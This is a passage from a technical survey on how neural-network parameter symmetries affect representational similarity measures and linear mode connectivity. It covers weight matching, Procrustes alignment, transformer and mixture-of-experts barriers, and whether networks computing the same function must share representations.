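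Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found a case in which the RSM drifts too. They start with four ReLU units whose incoming weight vectors have length 1 and point 90 degrees apart, like the arms of a cross. Let $\varphi$ be the angle by which the whole cross is turned. Units 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$ gives

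$$x=w_1(h_1-h_3)+w_2(h_2-h_4).$$

The next layer can therefore recover every input exactly, whatever the angle of the cross. But for $\varphi$ between 0 and 90 degrees, the inner product between the hidden vectors for the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which is 0 at $\varphi=0$ and 0.5 at 45 degrees. On the four inputs $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$, CKA between the networks at these two angles is only 0.82, although both compute the same function. Each ReLU removes negative values after the incoming weights are turned, so the hidden activations are not simply rotated.

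Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained autoencoders of this kind with SGD and weight decay, on two-dimensional inputs with no preferred direction. With four hidden units, the cross formed during training and kept turning afterward, and the RSM changed as it turned.

More units normally reduce the effect. When $n$ evenly spaced units cover the ring and $n$ is a multiple of 4, the cosine between the hidden vectors for two inputs 90 degrees apart can vary by

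$$\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n},$$

which is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.025 for sixteen. This may explain why the RSM of the ten-unit network was stable. But extra units do not help if they become redundant. In one autoencoder with 15 hidden units, strong SGD noise lined up the units along four directions, and the RSM continued to drift. A penalty on activity also left only four of 15 units active, and different runs ended at different angles.

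The drift of the RSM also depends on the data. The cross can turn freely only because all directions are equally common in the inputs and equally important for the task. If some directions were more common or more important, some angles could give a lower loss, and gradient descent would move the network toward them.

The same freedom can make separate runs look different. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders on 180 rotated versions of one image of a handwritten Japanese character. Among networks with the same number of active units, the CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91. A network's angle had no clear relationship with how well it reproduced the images.

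## Can the distance be removed by realigning the weights?

If two networks differ mainly in the order of their units, reordering one network's units should bring their weights closer together. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (2021) that, for wide enough networks, almost all the solutions SGD finds would lie in a single basin if their hidden units were suitably reordered. The loss barriers between networks trained from different seeds would then come from the arbitrary order of their units rather than from real differences between the solutions.

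*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* separates weak and strong versions of the claim that reordering neurons removes the loss barrier between networks. In the weak version, some reordering works for any two networks, but network A may need one order to match B and another to match C. The strong version, in which all the networks share a single basin, requires one order per network that works for every pair at once. Most experiments match networks in pairs, so they support only the weak version.

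Matching pairs separately can also give contradictory results. Unit 1 of A may match unit 5 of B, and unit 5 of B may match unit 9 of C, while a direct comparison matches unit 1 of A to unit 3 of C. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) presents an algorithm that avoids this by putting the units of all the networks into one shared order. If $P_i$ takes network $i$ into that order, the match from network $i$ to network $j$ is $P_j^{-1}P_i$, so following the matches from A to B to C and back to A always returns each unit to itself.

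### Matching units by their weights

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, introduced a practical search that they call weight matching. It looks for the reordering $P$ that brings network B's weights closest to network A's. Reordering does not change the length of a weight vector, so

$$\lVert\theta_A-P\theta_B\rVert^2=\lVert\theta_A\rVert^2+\lVert\theta_B\rVert^2-2\,\theta_A\cdot P\theta_B,$$

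and the smallest distance corresponds to the largest inner product. In a network with one hidden layer, this inner product is a sum over matched pairs of units, and each pair contributes the inner product of its two units' weights.

For example, take two networks with three hidden units each. Every unit has two incoming weights and one output weight, listed in that order. The table gives the inner product for each pair of units, one from each network.

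| | B1 (−1, 1, 1) | B2 (3, 1, 1) | B3 (2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1 (2, 1, 1)** | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| **A2 (2, 0, 1)** | −1 | 7 | 5 |
| **A3 (−1, 2, 1)** | 4 | 0 | 3 |

We need one entry from each row and each column, with the largest possible sum. The original order gives 0 + 7 + 3 = 10. Repeatedly taking the largest entry still allowed gives 8 + 5 + 4 = 17. The best choice leaves out the 8 and matches A1 with B3, A2 with B2 and A3 with B1, for a total of 18. This reduces the distance between the networks from 4.47 to 2, the smallest distance any reordering can achieve.

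This is a linear assignment problem. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly in time that grows with the cube of the number of units, even though the number of possible orderings grows much faster.

Deep networks are harder because the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbors. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that with more than two weight matrices, finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. Their algorithm therefore works on one layer at a time:

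1. Start with network B in its original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and keep the order of the other layers fixed. For every pair of units, one from A and one from B, add the inner product of their incoming weights to the inner product of their outgoing weights. Then solve the assignment problem for this table of scores.
3. Go through all the layers in random order, and repeat until nothing changes.

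No step can increase the distance, so the algorithm always stops, usually within seconds or minutes. It can stop at an order that no single-layer change improves, even if changing several layers together would.

### Matching by activations, and matching by rotation

Activation matching solves the same kind of assignment problem, but its table contains the inner products of the units' activations over a set of inputs. Each layer's table depends only on that layer's activations, so one pass through the layers is enough. Unlike weight matching, this method needs input data. Neither method uses the loss, so the closest match need not have the lowest barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also tried a third method, which adjusts the reordering to lower the loss of the network halfway between A and B. It gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation.

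For the residual stream of a transformer, a rotation can also preserve the function. Finding the best one is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Given two matrices $R_A$ and $R_B$ with corresponding rows, we want the rotation or reflection $O$ that minimizes $\lVert R_A-R_BO\rVert_F$. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation or reflection:

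$$R_B^{\top}R_A=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad O=UV^{\top}.$$

The formula keeps the two outer factors and discards the stretch $\Sigma$.

The two-unit networks from the first section, whose activations differ by a 90-degree rotation, provide a simple test. There,

$$R_B^{\top}R_A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-2\\8&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad O=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying B's activations by $O$ gives exactly A's activations, so the squared distance falls from 20 to 0. Swapping B's two units, which is the only way to reorder them, leaves a squared distance of 8 because the activations for inputs 3 and 4 still have the wrong sign.

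### The first results

In 2022, Ainsworth and colleagues reported the first zero barrier between independently trained ResNets, which were trained on CIFAR-10. Matching also lowered the barrier on ImageNet but did not remove it. They suggested that wider networks might do better. For simple fully connected networks, the barrier after matching was high at the start of training and fell gradually.

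They also constructed sets of weights that perform well but that no reordering can connect with a low-loss straight line. The conjecture concerns only solutions that SGD finds, so these examples do not contradict it. But because such weights exist, whether solutions share a single basin depends on which solutions training finds as well as on the architecture.

Theus and colleagues note that the zero-barrier ResNets used LayerNorm, and that Jordan and colleagues extended the result to batch normalization by recalibrating the network's statistics. Recalibration can help because it restores the variance lost when matched units are averaged. If two matched units have variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, their average has a variance of $(1+\rho)/2$. With a correlation of 0.4, the average keeps only 70% of the variance, and this reduction can accumulate over many layers. If recalibration removes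 a barrier, the barrier came partly from the averaging itself, but the corrected networks have the low loss, not the plain averages of the weights.

### Vision transformers and GPT-2

Reordering units was not enough for transformers. Theus and colleagues therefore used four classes of symmetry:

| Class | What it allows | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering | Feed-forward units with GELU |
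| Semi-permutation | Reordering, and splitting a unit or head into weighted copies | Units with ReLU, attention heads |
| Orthogonal | Rotation and reflection | Residual stream with RMSNorm |
| Invertible | Any invertible matrix | Query-key and value-output pairs inside a head |

They describe each class as a subset of the next. Permutations are orthogonal matrices and orthogonal matrices are invertible, but semi-permutations are not always orthogonal. For example, splitting a unit into two equal copies uses the column (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, while the columns of an orthogonal matrix have length 1. This does not affect their main experiments, because two networks with the same number of heads can only exchange whole heads.

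For each pair of networks, they look for one rotation of the residual stream, plus a reordering of the units and of the heads in each layer. To compare heads, they use the products $W^Q(W^K)^{\top}$ and $W^VW^O$, which the invertible maps leave unchanged. They compare three ways of finding the match:

- **Activation matching** follows an earlier method based on correlations between activations.
- **Weight matching** solves assignment problems for the units and heads and a Procrustes problem for the residual stream, and repeats these steps.
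- **Learned matching** starts from the weight-matching result. At each step it blends the two networks, measures the blend's loss on a batch of training data, and adjusts the rotation and reorderings to lower that loss. It always uses the nearest exact rotation or reordering, so the realigned network still computes its original function.

The experiments used small six-layer vision transformers, trained from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two six-layer GPT-2 models trained on books. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

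| Method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Only learned matching with rotation removed the barrier between the vision transformers. Weight matching alone removed 72% to 79% of it. For GPT-2, learned matching removed 91% of the barrier, leaving 0.41. With that barrier, the worst blend gives the correct next token about a third less probability, on geometric average, than expected from the endpoint losses.

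Learned matching uses the loss to choose the match, but any search that finds a suitable match counts as evidence, because the conjecture is only that one exists. The endpoints keep their original functions, and the barriers are low on test data that the search did not use. But a match tuned to one pair may not fit a third network. Theus and colleagues cite Ito and colleagues (2025), who argue that matches found through the loss transfer less well to other pairs than those found by weight matching. The zero barriers are therefore evidence for the weak version of the conjecture.

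Learned matching changed the reorderings from weight matching very little. It improved on weight matching by rotating the residual stream further, mostly by less than 45 degrees in any plane. When it started from the weight-matching solution, the barrier vanished within one or two epochs, but some barrier remained after 15 epochs without that starting point. The rotations that weight matching found had angles spread almost evenly around the circle, which supports the view that transformers trained from different seeds use arbitrarily rotated coordinates.

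The same method can place a narrow network inside a wider one. Theus and colleagues tested this on vision transformers with embeddings of 256 and 512 dimensions. They found that blends nearer the wider network had no excess loss, but the loss rose noticeably close to the narrower one.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to larger language models. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), the barrier stays low for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights but is significantly higher for OLMo-7B, so size alone does not determine it. Speck and Shepard did not match the GPT-2 seeds before measuring their barrier of 4.93, so symmetry could account for much of it.

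### Relaxing exact symmetry

Theus and colleagues also tried soft permutations, which can match one unit to a mixture of several. A soft permutation is a matrix of nonnegative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Using one often lowered the loss halfway between the networks, but the realigned network no longer computed its original function.

Soft matching changes the network's function because mixing units before a nonlinearity gives a different result from mixing them afterward. Suppose two ReLU units receive the inputs 2 and −2. Averaging the inputs gives 0, and the ReLU of 0 is 0. Averaging the outputs, 2 and 0, gives 1. A low-loss line to a softly matched network therefore ends at a network that computes a different function from the trained one. Theus and colleagues could bring the endpoint closer to the trained network's function by including blends from the whole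 line in the search, but this tended to reduce the gain in the middle of the line. Soft matching may be useful for merging models, but it does not show that the original networks share a basin up to symmetry.

### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes to the output. Some versions use only the few experts with the highest gate scores. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, studied the symmetries of such layers. Reordering the experts together with their gate weights preserves the function, and so does adding the same amount to every gate score. They prove that the gate has no other symmetries, under mild conditions when all experts are active and stricter ones when only some are. The exception is a gate that selects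 a single expert, where multiplying every gate score by the same positive number also preserves the function.

Adding the same amount to every gate score cannot affect the barrier, because it shifts all the scores in every blend equally. So only the order of the experts and of the units inside them needs matching. The method first matches whole experts by comparing either their gate weights or their internal weights, then applies weight matching to the units in each pair.

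For a layer with four experts, Tran and colleagues could check all 24 orders. On average, the order their method chose ranked between second and fifth. Its barrier exceeded the best order's by at most 3.4% of the difference between the barrier without matching and the barrier with the best order. After matching, they found low-loss straight lines between networks for several kinds of mixture-of-experts layer, in image and language models.

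However, the networks in these experiments were not fully independent. Tran and colleagues took a pretrained transformer, replaced the feed-forward network in one or all layers with a new mixture of experts, and trained only the new parts from different seeds. The two networks shared the same attention weights and residual-stream coordinates, so aligning them required no rotation. The results show that matching can align experts, but they don't show that it would connect two mixture-of-experts models trained separately from scratch.

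### Networks with fewer symmetries

A barrier between ordinary networks may remain because the search for a matching failed. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* by building networks with fewer symmetries, which need no matching.

The first method sets some of each unit's incoming weights to random values and never trains them. Each unit has a different pattern of fixed weights, so the units are no longer interchangeable. The second method replaces the usual nonlinear function with one that multiplies each unit's input by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on a fixed random mixture of all the inputs to the layer. The two networks in a pair have the same fixed values but different random starting values for everything else.

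The table compares the barriers at the midpoint between two networks.

| Network and data | Ordinary | Ordinary, after matching | Mixed nonlinear function | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | about 0 | 0.12 | about 0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, 8 times as wide | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

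With fixed weights, the barrier was 72% lower for the ordinary ResNet and 99% lower for the wide one. Matching lowered it by only 38% and 81%, respectively. This suggests that symmetry causes most of the barrier in these networks, and that matching by reordering removes only part of that effect. Both methods lowered the barrier more in the wide ResNet, as the conjecture would predict.

But fixing weights does more than remove symmetries. The fixed values need to be much larger than typical trained weights, and both networks share them, so the networks have common features from the start. This could make their solutions more alike. Fixed weights also restrict what the networks can learn. In a separate collection of small ResNets, average test accuracy was 64.0% with fixed weights and 73.8% without, and the most strongly modified networks took up to 72 epochs to reach an accuracy that ordinary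 ones reached in about 11.

For the second method, Lim and colleagues prove that the mixed function itself no longer allows units to be reordered and scaled, yet the barriers fell by only 23% to 44%, possibly because approximate symmetries remain. If reordering the units changes the function only slightly, two networks can still settle into different orders, with a barrier between them. The share of the barrier due to symmetry therefore probably lies between the two methods' estimates, but the experiment cannot determine it exactly.

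### Curved paths

Even without matching, a curved path of low loss can often connect two trained networks. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler et al., 2018) and *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov et al., 2018) both report such paths. One way to find them is to bend the path through an extra point between the two networks and train that point to lower the average loss along the path.

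A network with two linear hidden units shows how this can work. Let $f(x)=(a_1b_1+a_2b_2)x$, with the target $f(x)=x$ and the loss $(1-a_1b_1-a_2b_2)^2$. The settings $a=b=(1,0)$ and $a=b=(-1,0)$ both have a loss of zero. Halfway along the straight line between them, all the weights are zero and the loss is 1. But the path

$$a=b=(\cos s,\ \sin s),\qquad 0\le s\le180^{\circ},$$

joins the same two settings, and its loss is always $(1-\cos^2s-\sin^2s)^2=0$. With a single hidden unit there is no such path, because its weight would have to pass through zero.

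Sometimes two solutions can be joined by a zero-loss path, even a curved one, only after the hidden units of one network are reordered. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves this for linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices. For instance, if $W_2W_1$ must equal the identity matrix, the determinant of $W_1$ can never be zero, so no zero-loss path can join a solution where it is positive to one where it is negative. Swapping two hidden units changes the determinant's sign, which puts both solutions on the same side.

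Curved paths are weaker evidence than straight ones because the route is trained, whereas a straight line is fixed by its endpoints. A large network has so many low-loss settings that a search can link almost any two solutions, and the networks along the way may compute different functions. Such a path also gives no reason to expect that averaging the two networks' weights will work. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that low-loss straight lines typically appear only when the networks have the same early training or after matching has removed the effect of symmetries.

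### What a barrier can prove

Swapping units can create a barrier between two copies of the same function, as in the six-weight network. Matching usually succeeds in such cases. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) shuffled the units of trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18 networks, and weight matching restored every unit to its original place (*Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*).

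A method that realigns shuffled copies of a network may still do poorly on independently trained networks, which have no exact match to recover. Horioka and colleagues also studied neural radiance fields, networks that store a three-dimensional scene and produce images of it from any viewpoint. One existing search method put about 99% of a shuffled network's units back in place but barely helped with networks trained from different starting weights. Weight matching did better, and their own method did better still. Their method works through the layers from input to output and keeps the matches flexible at first, so an early mistake does less damage.

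The table gives the image quality halfway between two independently trained networks, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (higher is better) and averaged over eight scenes.

| Method | Quality at the midpoint (dB) |
|---|---|
| No matching | 6.2 |
| Weight matching | 11.1 |
| Horioka and colleagues' method | 14.4 |
| Activation matching | 16.2 |

The networks and their functions were the same in every row, and other reorderings reduced the error further than weight matching did. Some of the error left after weight matching must therefore come from the search. Activation matching did best here but worst for Theus and colleagues' transformers, so no single method is a reliable test. A barrier that remains after matching can come from different functions, a failed search, or symmetries that the search did not cover. Comparing the networks' outputs directly can show whether the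 functions differ, at least on the inputs tested.

The weights can still be far apart after the barrier is removed. If two weight vectors have the same length $r$ and the cosine between them is $c$, they are $r\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ apart. Matching that raised the cosine from 0 to 0.5 would leave 71% of the distance, and halving the distance would take a cosine of 0.75.

Lim and colleagues found low barriers between distant networks. For their graph networks, holding some weights constant during training lowered the average barrier from 1.45 to 0.07, but the average distance per weight fell by only 9%. In their collection of small ResNets, the networks with some weights held constant were 50% farther apart than ordinary ones. Basins can therefore be very wide, and realigning the weights can remove a barrier while leaving most of the distance.

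Representational similarity can also stay fairly high when a barrier appears. In *The Triangle of Similarity*, Sirikova and Chan (2026) compared trained image models with pruned copies, made by setting the smallest weights to zero. With 40% of the weights removed, the barrier for vision transformers exceeded 40 percentage points of accuracy, while CKA stayed above 0.7. The copies kept their units in the original order, so a difference in ordering cannot explain the barrier.

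Sirikova and Chan conclude that the function is more fragile than the representation. The barrier is weak evidence for this, because they define it as a drop in accuracy along the straight line between the weights, and the pruned model at the end of that line had lost much of its accuracy. Moving along the line only shrinks the removed weights to zero, so accuracy could fall steadily without any barrier in the usual sense. The accuracy of the pruned models is better evidence. It fell sharply while CKA remained fairly high, so a network can keep much of its internal geometry and still do its task far worse.

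## Does the same function require the same representation?

Pruning can change a network's function while leaving much of its internal geometry in place. Two networks can also compute exactly the same function with almost unrelated representations. Learning the same function therefore doesn't by itself explain why trained networks have highly similar representations.

### Inserting a matrix between two layers

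Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied a two-layer linear network, $\hat y=W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ preserves the output for any invertible matrix $Q$. Each hidden vector $h$ becomes $Qh$, so the inner product $h_i^{\top}h_j$ of two hidden vectors becomes $h_i^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,h_j$. A rotation leaves the representational similarity matrix (RSM) unchanged, but other choices of $Q$ can change it drastically.

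Suppose the hidden layer has 100 units with uncorrelated activations of equal variance. In one copy of the network, multiply the first unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. In another copy, do the same to the second unit. Both copies compute the original function, but the CKA between them is only 298/10,099, or about 0.03.

If the training inputs are linearly independent and the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, we can choose any linearly independent hidden vectors, one per input. Some $W_1$ produces these vectors, and some $W_2$ turns them into the required outputs. For a task in which a network learns where items belong in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant.

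Similar representations do not imply similar functions either, since changing only $W_2$ changes the function but not the hidden activations. Function and representation can therefore each change while the other stays the same.

### What makes the geometry unique

The freedom disappears if we ask for the smallest weights. The singular value decomposition writes the function's matrix as $USV^{\top}$, where the diagonal entries of $S$ are the factors by which the function amplifies different input directions. Among all networks that compute this function, those with the smallest $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ have the form

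$$W_1=R\sqrt S\,V^{\top},\qquad W_2=U\sqrt S\,R^{\top},$$

where $R$ is any matrix with orthonormal columns. If the columns of $X$ are the inputs, the RSM is $X^{\top}VSV^{\top}X$. $R$ cancels, so the geometry is unique up to rotation and reflection.

For example, suppose a two-layer network multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and keeps the second unchanged. The sum of squared weights is smallest when the layers split the amplification evenly. Each layer then multiplies the first coordinate by 2, and the sum is 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10. If the second layer did all the amplification, the sum would be 1 + 1 + 16 + 1 = 19.

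Another rule minimizes the sum of the squared sizes of the hidden activations and the output weights, $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$. It also gives a unique RSM, which depends only on the outputs. In the hierarchy task, this RSM shows the hierarchy, while the RSM for the smallest weights also reflects the input statistics. The two rules agree when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

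Braun and colleagues then asked which practical advantages would favor such networks. Noise in the inputs raises the expected loss by an amount proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$. That amount depends only on the product of the two matrices, so $Q$ cancels and a network can resist input noise with almost any hidden geometry. Performance on new data also depends only on the product, so it doesn't constrain the geometry either.

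Noise in the weights is different. Take the two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ with the target $f(x)=x$, and add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to both weights. At $x=1$, a network with $ab=1$ has an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2(a^2+b^2)+\sigma^4.$$

For small $\sigma$, this is about $2\sigma^2$ at $a=b=1$ but $100\sigma^2$ at $a=10$, $b=0.1$. In larger linear networks, the expected loss rises with $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ if the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled. The networks least affected by weight noise therefore all have the same RSM.

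Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. The predicted probabilities could still change, so this did not necessarily preserve the function. Separately, they preserved the function exactly by rescaling units, duplicating them, or adding units with no effect on the output. When they added noise to the weights, test accuracy fell faster in the modified networks than in the original. It fell less with duplicated units because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

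### Essential and auxiliary features

A ReLU layer does not allow an arbitrary $Q$. Theiss and colleagues prove that the symmetries in their catalog of networks with one hidden layer change the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by reversing these steps. A feature here is the list of one unit's activations on all the probe inputs. Without centering, the RSM is a sum with one term per unit, so we can follow what each operation does to it. For ReLU networks, the sum splits into two parts:

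$$K=\underbrace{\sum_\ell \gamma_\ell\, f_\ell f_\ell^{\top}}_{\text{essential}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \gamma_k\, u_ku_k^{\top}}_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

A ReLU unit bends the function along the boundary where it switches on. If the function has a bend there, every network on the function's symmetry orbit must have at least one unit with that boundary, and the corresponding feature $f_\ell$ is essential. An auxiliary feature $u_k$ comes from units whose bends cancel or that have no effect on the output. Scaling the units can give each feature any positive weight $\gamma$, so auxiliary features can far outweigh the essential ones without eliminating them.

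### Two ways to solve XOR

In the XOR task, a network has to output class 1 if two inputs have different signs and class 0 if they have the same sign. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU units on the four points $(\pm1,\pm1)$. The 296 networks that reached a loss below $10^{-12}$ fell into six types, which form two families. In one family the output depends only on $x_2-x_1$, and in the other only on $x_1+x_2$. The families give the same outputs on the four training points but not elsewhere. At $(0,0)$, the first outputs class 0 and the second class 1.

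The table gives the hidden activations of one network from each family, in multiples of $\sqrt2$.

| Input | Network A ($x_2-x_1$) | Network B ($x_1+x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 1, 2 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 2, 1 |

We now add a third unit to A, with the incoming weights and bias of B's first unit, both multiplied by $\sqrt{10}$, and an output weight of zero. The new network, A+, computes exactly the same function as A. Theiss and colleagues compare RSMs by the correlation between their off-diagonal entries. The next table shows this correlation alongside CKA.

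| Pair | Same function? | Correlation between RSMs | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | no | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| A and A+ | yes | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| A+ and B | no | 0.995 | 0.97 |

A+ is nearly identical to B and very different from A on both scores. One unit that does not affect the output was enough to produce both halves of the double dissociation.

Wider networks have more room for such changes. Theiss and colleagues fix a reference RSM and consider all ReLU networks on one orbit. The range of possible correlations with the reference grows with each added unit until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function. With $P$ probe inputs and at least $P-1$ input dimensions, the limiting range normally extends arbitrarily close to −1 and 1. Adding $P(P-1)/2-1$ units to the smallest network for the function is always enough to reach the limit. This is 44 units for 10 images and 4,949 for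 100.

### Minimum weights in a ReLU network

Choosing the smallest weights can restore a unique geometry here too. If a unit's incoming weights and bias have length $w$ and its output weights have length $a$, its contribution to the function is proportional to $wa$, but it adds $w^2+a^2$ to the sum of squared weights. For a given contribution, the sum is smallest when $w=a$. Units that contribute nothing only increase the sum, so minimizing it removes their features. Each essential feature then has a weight equal to the size of its contribution. For $f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the features' weights are 2 and 1, however wide the network is. In the XOR example, minimizing the sum removes the third unit of A+ and rebalances the other two. It rebalances the two units of A in the same way, so A and A+ end up with the same geometry.

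The first of the uniqueness proof's two conditions is that the essential units can produce the whole function on their own. The four-unit network that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained to reproduce its input fails this condition. Its function has no bends, so the network has no essential units, and its representational similarity matrix kept drifting despite weight decay.

The second condition concerns the direction each unit faces. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias by the output weights gives one product for each essential boundary. If these products are linearly independent, the geometry is unique. For the tent-shaped function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, the products are (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, −1), which add to zero. This network and its flipped copy can therefore both have the smallest possible weights, although their hidden activations differ.

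Minimizing the weights also does not determine which function a network learns. The two most common types of XOR network, which account for 171 of the 296 successful runs, belong to different families. Theiss and colleagues list a representative of each type. Both representatives already have the smallest weights for their functions, but the CKA between them is 0.20.

### Do the data and the task force networks to agree?

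Trained networks may have similar representations because they all model the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They report that larger vision and language models assign more similar distances between inputs, even when a vision model is compared with a language model. The paper's preprint, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), attributes this to the demands of tasks and data combined with greater model capacity, and suggests that a preference for simple solutions may contribute.

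*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) puts more weight on the variety of tasks. If the tasks together depend on all the variables behind the data, a network has to represent all of them. But in Braun and colleagues' linear network, which must keep the information that its outputs require, $Q$ can still stretch and mix that information. Shared tasks therefore explain why networks represent the same information better than they explain why the geometry is similar.

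A task can also constrain one part of a network and leave another part free to vary. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that the neurons producing the slow theta rhythm stayed fairly separate from the others in every training run, while the relations among the groups producing three faster rhythms varied from run to run.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the reported convergence came from how researchers measured it. They repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, and corrected each score for the level expected by chance. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected CKA did not increase systematically with model size. The correlation stayed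 at about 0.85 for a score based on how many of an input's ten nearest neighbors two models share. They conclude that models come to agree on which inputs are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

This weakens the case for a common geometry across very different models. It matters less for comparisons between seeds, where the networks share the same data, task, width and depth, so differences in model size cannot create a trend.

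### Do harder tasks allow fewer solutions?

Cao and Yamins (2024) proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to solve it and the more alike the solutions must be. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems about networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, in *Contravariance Theory*.

Their first theorem shows that if two networks' representations match up to a linear map and a constant shift, just before the nonlinearity in two neighboring layers, then every used unit in one network has a counterpart in the other, up to scale. For ReLU, a unit is used if some inputs switch it on, others switch it off, and it affects the next layer. Such a unit creates a bend in the next layer's activity that the linear map cannot remove, so the other network must have a unit that bends in the same place. If a task requires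 at least $m$ used units in a layer of width $d$, at least $m/d$ of the units must match. With 600 used units out of 768, that is 78%.

A second theorem shows that if two networks match at the last layer, the units in their earlier layers match too. It assumes that no layer has redundant units and that the weights lie outside an exceptional set, which random weights would fall in with probability zero. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that trained weights are not random, but they see no reason why training would favor this set.

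The argument also needs data that reveal where the bends are. On the four XOR points, networks A and B have identical outputs and no spare units, but their units do not match.

Some experimental evidence fits the theory. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Thobani and colleagues, who trained image classifiers from different seeds. The networks' representations were close to linearly equivalent before each nonlinearity. The nonlinearity reduced this similarity, and the next layer's weights restored it.

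The theory could also explain why Kapoor and colleagues found no matching individual units in vision transformers. Yamins and Nayebi show that the residual stream has no preferred axes, so its coordinates do not have to match, but the units in the feed-forward layers and the attention heads do. Kapoor and colleagues could have missed these matches if they looked only at the residual stream.

Even if all the units match, CKA can still be low. Yamins and Nayebi agree with Theiss and colleagues that two networks can have the same features but different numbers of copies of each, and that this can change the RSM arbitrarily. Yamins and Nayebi separate the RSM into a core that the task constrains and a remainder that symmetries generate, and they prove their matching result only for the core.

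### The dispute about width

Theiss and colleagues object that harder tasks narrow the choice of representations only if the network's size stays the same. In practice, people use larger models for harder tasks, and the extra units may add as much freedom as the task removes. On this view, task difficulty alone cannot explain why networks learn similar representations.

Yamins and Nayebi answer that what matters is the share of a layer's units that the task uses, $m/d$, rather than the number of weights. A model with very many weights can still use most of its units. They expect the share to be moderate or high because language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the added units do useful work. This evidence is indirect because they have not measured the share, but they suggest estimating it by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

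The objection is limited because Theiss and colleagues show which representations a network with one hidden layer can have for a given function, but not how often training produces them. We chose the third unit in A+, which has an output weight of zero and large incoming weights, to imitate another network. There is no obvious reason for training to produce such a unit, and weight decay would shrink its incoming weights.

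### Does training favor small or robust weights?

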